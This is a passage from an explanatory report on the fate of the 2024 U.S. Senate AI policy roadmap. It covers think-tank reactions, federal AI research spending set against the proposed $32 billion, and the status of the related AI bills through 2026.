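Some groups liked the roadmap because it avoided the stricter regulation that others wanted. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that it did not include a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* welcomed the move away from mandatory licensing and audits, which had been prominent in earlier debates. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, promised to help "bring this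 roadmap to life".

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who had attended the forum on AI risks, made the fullest argument. She thought that Europe had regulated too early and that it now feared falling behind. She wrote that some problems might need new rules, but Congress could handle many others with guidelines or incentives. Her example was a House bill to support technologies that protect privacy. She also wanted a national plan to get AI into wider use, since research alone would not spread AI's benefits.

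Venkatasubramanian's forum statement, *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), contains a good reply to this. He reported that executives and engineers had told him a company gains nothing by adopting safeguards if it loses business in the short term to competitors that don't. Unlike guidelines, a rule that applies to everyone removes that problem. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Biden White House's "AI Bill of Rights", added historical examples in her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023), such as the Clean Air Act, which encouraged carmakers to use catalytic converters. These examples show that regulation can encourage innovation, but not that any particular AI rule would, so Omaar's advice to choose rules carefully still stands.

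In *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), the libertarian magazine Reason welcomed the lack of rules and judged that the roadmap "could have been a lot worse". It questioned the senators' certainty about the $32 billion in proposed funding, since Goldman Sachs expected private investment in AI to reach $200 billion by 2025. That comparison isn't decisive, because companies have little reason to pay for some items on the senators' list, such as government testing.

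### Did the critics first endorse the money?

According to the senators' summary, everyone at the innovation forum supported funding at or above the level NSCAI proposed. Nelson, Venkatasubramanian and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, all attended, and all three criticized the roadmap less than seven months later. Nelson called it "stripped of our shared values", Venkatasubramanian felt "disappointment and sadness", and Givens wrote that Congress had to do more than acknowledge risks. They could seem to have backed the plan and then turned against it.

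The attendees probably all wanted substantial funding, but the only evidence that all 21 endorsed NSCAI's figure of $32 billion is the senators' own summary. Venkatasubramanian told TIME that Schumer had asked for a show of hands on whether AI innovation would require significant federal funding, and that every hand went up. TIME's account of the question doesn't include an amount. In his prepared closing remarks that day, Schumer said "almost all" of the experts had called for robust investment, and he told reporters there was "just about universality", according to Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023). None of the three critics mentioned $32 billion in their written statements.

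Even if they did accept it, they could still object to the lack of rules without being inconsistent, because they had asked for funding and rules together. In her *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), Givens urged Congress to "combine regulation with research investments", and she wanted mandatory audits and a ban on discrimination by AI systems. Venkatasubramanian backed the CREATE AI Act but also wanted companies to show their work to an independent authority.

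Venkatasubramanian also complained that the money would fund "extremely narrow technical investigations", although many participants had asked for research on AI's effects in society. The senators did not name bias as a research topic, although Givens had specifically wanted federal research to address it. AI Now objected to the spending itself, which it thought could do harm. Nobody from AI Now was on the list for that forum.

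### Where Brookings fits

Without a written verdict from Brookings scholars, the comparison has to rely mostly on what they said before and after the roadmap.

| Argument | Nearest Brookings material | Where the written record is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | Harrison and Turner Lee asked for disclosure, enforcement and redress in 2023 | Whether the roadmap did enough about bias |
| Public money and market power | Turner Lee asked Congress in 2025 to restore research funding | Whether the $32 billion would entrench large firms |
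| Process | Harrison said the high-impact forum was too short | Whether the forums were a stalling tactic or should have been public |
| Catastrophic risk | Korinek mentioned AI safety briefly in 2023 | Whether the roadmap took extreme risks seriously enough |
| Overall verdict | The TechTank page reports other people's criticism | Whether its hosts agreed |

The overlap is clearest on civil rights. Harrison and Turner Lee wanted much of what the ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee later found missing from the roadmap, and Turner Lee also proposed a right to sue, which went beyond the remedies in either group's statement. Harrison was also unhappy with the forum she attended, which gave 16 people two hours. She told Miller that there weren't many guardrails to make banks look for fairer algorithms, and that she had run out of time to raise the issue again. She made this complaint about the format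 six months before the roadmap, and did not accuse the senators of stalling.

The Brookings page is less enthusiastic in tone than pieces from two other Washington think tanks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* praised the senators for having "carefully balanced" AI's benefits and dangers. *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024), a post from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called the roadmap "a genuine bipartisan compromise" and welcomed the absence of licensing and research pauses. The difference in tone may partly reflect each organisation's rules, since the Bipartisan Policy Center was speaking as an organisation, which Brookings doesn't do.

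The closest match to Brookings is the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which also discussed the roadmap on a podcast. *Schumer's AI Policy Roadmap, U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue, and the Replicator Initiative* spends just under nine minutes on the subject, according to its episode notes. Like the Brookings page, the notes don't include the speakers' opinions of the roadmap.

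## What became of the $32 billion and the missing rules?

Congress never passed the emergency appropriation the four senators asked for, and it passed few of the rules they suggested. As of December 2026, the main exception is the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, though the roadmap probably had little to do with its passage.

### Spending stayed near $3 billion a year

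The official figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on federal computing research. Its AI totals include military research, so the table leaves out the Pentagon and its research agency, DARPA.

| Fiscal year | Roadmap's schedule | Non-defense AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion (actual) |
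| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) |

The 2026 figure is what the Trump administration requested, and Congress gave some agencies far more than it requested. For example, the administration requested $3.9 billion for the whole National Science Foundation and Congress enacted $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. So actual AI spending in 2026 is probably higher than $2.2 billion. But if it only matched the 2025 level, it would be about a tenth of what the senators wanted.

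NITRD, the federal program that collects these figures, counts research mainly about AI plus the AI-related part of other work, such as robotics and data analysis. This count is fairly generous, since nearly a third of the 2024 figure is National Institutes of Health work whose main subject isn't AI. But it covers only the research part of the senators' $32 billion request, leaving out several other items such as repairs to NIST's buildings and grants to election offices.

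Agencies received a little supplemental money on top of their regular appropriations. Under the main AI heading, non-defense agencies reported about $78 million in supplemental funding for fiscal 2024 and $5 million for 2025. The government had reported about $76 million for 2023, before the roadmap existed, so there is no sign of the "surge" that Schumer described.

The first step of the schedule was never realistic, because fiscal 2024 had less than five months left when the roadmap came out. The second step needed a large increase in fiscal 2025, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress funded research and development at 2024 levels that year.

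Plans for fiscal 2027 include more money for AI in some areas. The administration proposed $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, Government Executive (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, pledged $5 billion for AI in science while telling a House committee that overall federal research funding would fall, according to Scientific American (2026). Even if the whole pledge were new money for a single year, it would be less than a sixth of the $32 billion.

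The complaint that the roadmap was strong on money and weak on rules therefore describes its text accurately, but not what followed. Because the $32 billion never came, AI Now's worry that it would entrench the largest technology companies remains untested.

### Where the bills stand

A bill that hasn't become law expires when a Congress ends, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The 118th Congress, which received the roadmap, ended in January 2025. In the table, a bill "on the calendar" had cleared its committee and was waiting for the full Senate to take it up.

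| Bill | At the end of the 118th Congress | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | On the calendar | Back in the Senate as S. 4441 in 2026; a House version had cleared committee by June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Out of committee, not passed | Senator Young promised to reintroduce it |
| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) | In committee | Back as S. 3809 in February 2026; still in committee in May |
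| Take It Down Act | Not passed by Congress | Law since 19 May 2025 |
| Ban on deceptive AI fakes of candidates (S. 2770) and AI disclaimers in political ads (S. 3875) | Both on the calendar after a senator blocked them | The ban came back as S. 1213 in March 2025; still in committee in June 2026 |
| Voluntary AI guidelines for election offices (S. 3897) | On the calendar | Back as S. 2346 in July 2025; still in committee in June 2026 |

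The 118th Congress also ended without passing two other requested measures, the Workforce DATA Act (S. 2138), on automation's effects on jobs, and a comprehensive privacy law. In September 2025, Turner Lee was still asking Congress to act on privacy.

The CREATE AI Act should have been the easiest bill to pass, because it was the only one the senators explicitly said they wanted passed, and three of the four already supported it. Heinrich introduced it in July 2023, with Young and Rounds among the original cosponsors, according to GovInfo (2023), the government's publishing service. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, and a House committee approved an identical bill by voice vote that September. But the Commerce Committee didn't formally send the bill to the full Senate until 17 December, about two weeks before the Congress ended.

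The same three senators and Cory Booker reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2026, FedScoop reported. The House version is further along and has passed the full Science Committee, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Researchers have already been able to use some of what the bill would set up, because the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the research resource before the roadmap came out. The bill would give the resource a permanent legal basis.

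Congress took no action on the AI Grand Challenges Act after the day senators introduced it in 2024, according to Congress Docket's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024* (2024). The reintroduced version would have the National Science Foundation offer prizes of at least $1 million for using AI to solve specific problems, according to *Booker, Rounds, Heinrich, Lieu, and Obernolte Reintroduce Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act*, from Senator Cory Booker's office. LegiList's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists only one action on that version, its referral to the Commerce Committee.

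Congress passed some AI provisions in December 2024 as part of the annual defense policy act. Mintz (2024), a law firm that tracks AI legislation, called them the first and probably the only ones of the 118th Congress. They direct defense agencies to start pilot programs and adopt more AI, but Mintz judged that they don't substantially regulate its use.

### The AI Safety Institute

The senators wanted money for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST without legislation. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have established the institute in law. According to Akin's *Sens. Cantwell, Young, Blackburn, and Hickenlooper Unveil AI Innovation Act* (2024), the institute would have promoted voluntary standards, so even this bill would not have forced companies to test their models.

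Schumer and Rounds cosponsored the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (GovInfo, 2024). After the November 2024 election, members of both parties made a late push for a permanent AI Safety Institute, possibly through the defense act. The institute's future was in doubt because Donald Trump had promised to repeal the executive order behind it, NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported.

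The attempt failed, in part because of Ted Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), he saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach, although industry supported them. In committee he had proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar. No other senator supported that amendment, but Cruz and a few other Republicans still kept several AI bills out of must-pass year-end legislation.

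No law defined the institute's purpose, so the next administration was free to change it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, with aims that include global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance". The plan would give more money to the organisation the senators wanted to fund, but partly for a different purpose.

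Congress also made little progress on testing models before release. The most closely related bill to get through the Commerce Committee was the VET Act, which dealt with AI auditing. Axios reported in December 2024 that it was unlikely to advance that year, and the office of its sponsor, John Hickenlooper, promised to bring it back.

### Election fakes and intimate images

The election bills had the best chance of producing binding rules quickly, because the Rules Committee had approved them the day the roadmap was released. On 31 July 2024 the committee's chair, Amy Klobuchar, asked the Senate to pass the ban and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects.

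Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected to both bills. She called the ban "overly broad" and warned that its vague terms would chill protected speech (Congressional Record, 2024). Klobuchar, who had already told the Senate that the bill exempted parody, satire and news reporting, replied that its lead Republican sponsor was Josh Hawley, a conservative, and that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly. Fischer objected to the disclaimer bill because she thought it revived failed proposals that burdened free speech (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2024). That objection is weaker because, as Klobuchar pointed out, the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws.

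Klobuchar didn't ask for a vote that day on the third bill, which called for voluntary guidelines. It didn't advance beyond the calendar either, according to Bill Sponsor's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024). Its successor and the new version of the ban have both stayed in committee, according to Congress Docket's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025) and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025).

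The roadmap had supported considering a law on intimate deepfakes, and one such bill, the Take It Down Act, nearly passed in 2024. Congressional leaders put it in the year-end spending bill, as Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024) reported on 18 December. A day later, a replacement bill that Trump endorsed left it out, according to Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024).

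The new Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) within five months, and it became law. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal rule in May 2026. Platforms can face penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

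With this rule, Congress did impose binding duties backed by a penalty, but they fall on people who post the images and platforms that host them. The rule doesn't require AI developers to test their models, and it doesn't cover the decisions about jobs, loans and housing that concerned Harrison and Turner Lee.

Several current proposals would extend protections against fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of intimate deepfakes sue, a narrow version of the right Turner Lee wanted for AI harms in general. The Senate passed it in 2024 and again in January 2026, but it has stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would make platforms remove AI images of people who hadn't licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary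 Committee* (2026). The roadmap had asked committees to consider this kind of protection for people's likenesses. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists another bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, aimed at digital impersonation.

### Did the 2024 election stop the rest?

The bills may have stalled because Republicans won the Senate and the White House in November 2024, not because of the roadmap's wording. Schumer favored this explanation, saying that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year but that Senate Republicans backed out after the election. That is one side's account, though Axios also found little interest in Congress in taking big steps before the Republicans took over.

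The election can't explain the delays that came before it. Fischer blocked the election bills more than three months earlier, while Democrats still ran the Senate. The Commerce Committee rescheduled its work on AI bills several times and approved ten of them only on July 31. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) already described the bills' chances in an election year as very slim. As majority leader, Schumer could have scheduled ordinary votes on the election bills, but that would have taken days of Senate time and usually 60 votes. Any bill or appropriation also needed to pass the House, which Republicans had controlled since 2023.

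Congress still made some progress under Republican control. It passed the Take It Down Act and rejected deep cuts to the National Science Foundation, and the CREATE AI Act moved through a House committee. Republicans have also disagreed among themselves. In the summer of 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was still trying to win Trump's and Cruz's support for her own package of digital legislation, while the House advanced a rival children's online safety package, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The election probably made new rules for AI developers much less likely after January 2025, but it explains less of the failure in 2024.

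Senators had introduced all but one of the bills in the table before the roadmap came out, so it can't have prompted most of them. Schumer told the Senate in July 2024 that the election bills reflected some of the roadmap's ideas, but BillTrack50 (2023) dates the ban to September 2023. At most, the roadmap and Schumer's pressure on committee chairs may have helped the Commerce Committee approve its ten bills in summer 2024.

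The exception is the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar introduced a month after the roadmap. Cruz probably would have pursued it anyway, since he opposed much of the rest of the agenda and Congress was already considering other bills on intimate deepfakes, but given the timing, the roadmap could have had some influence.
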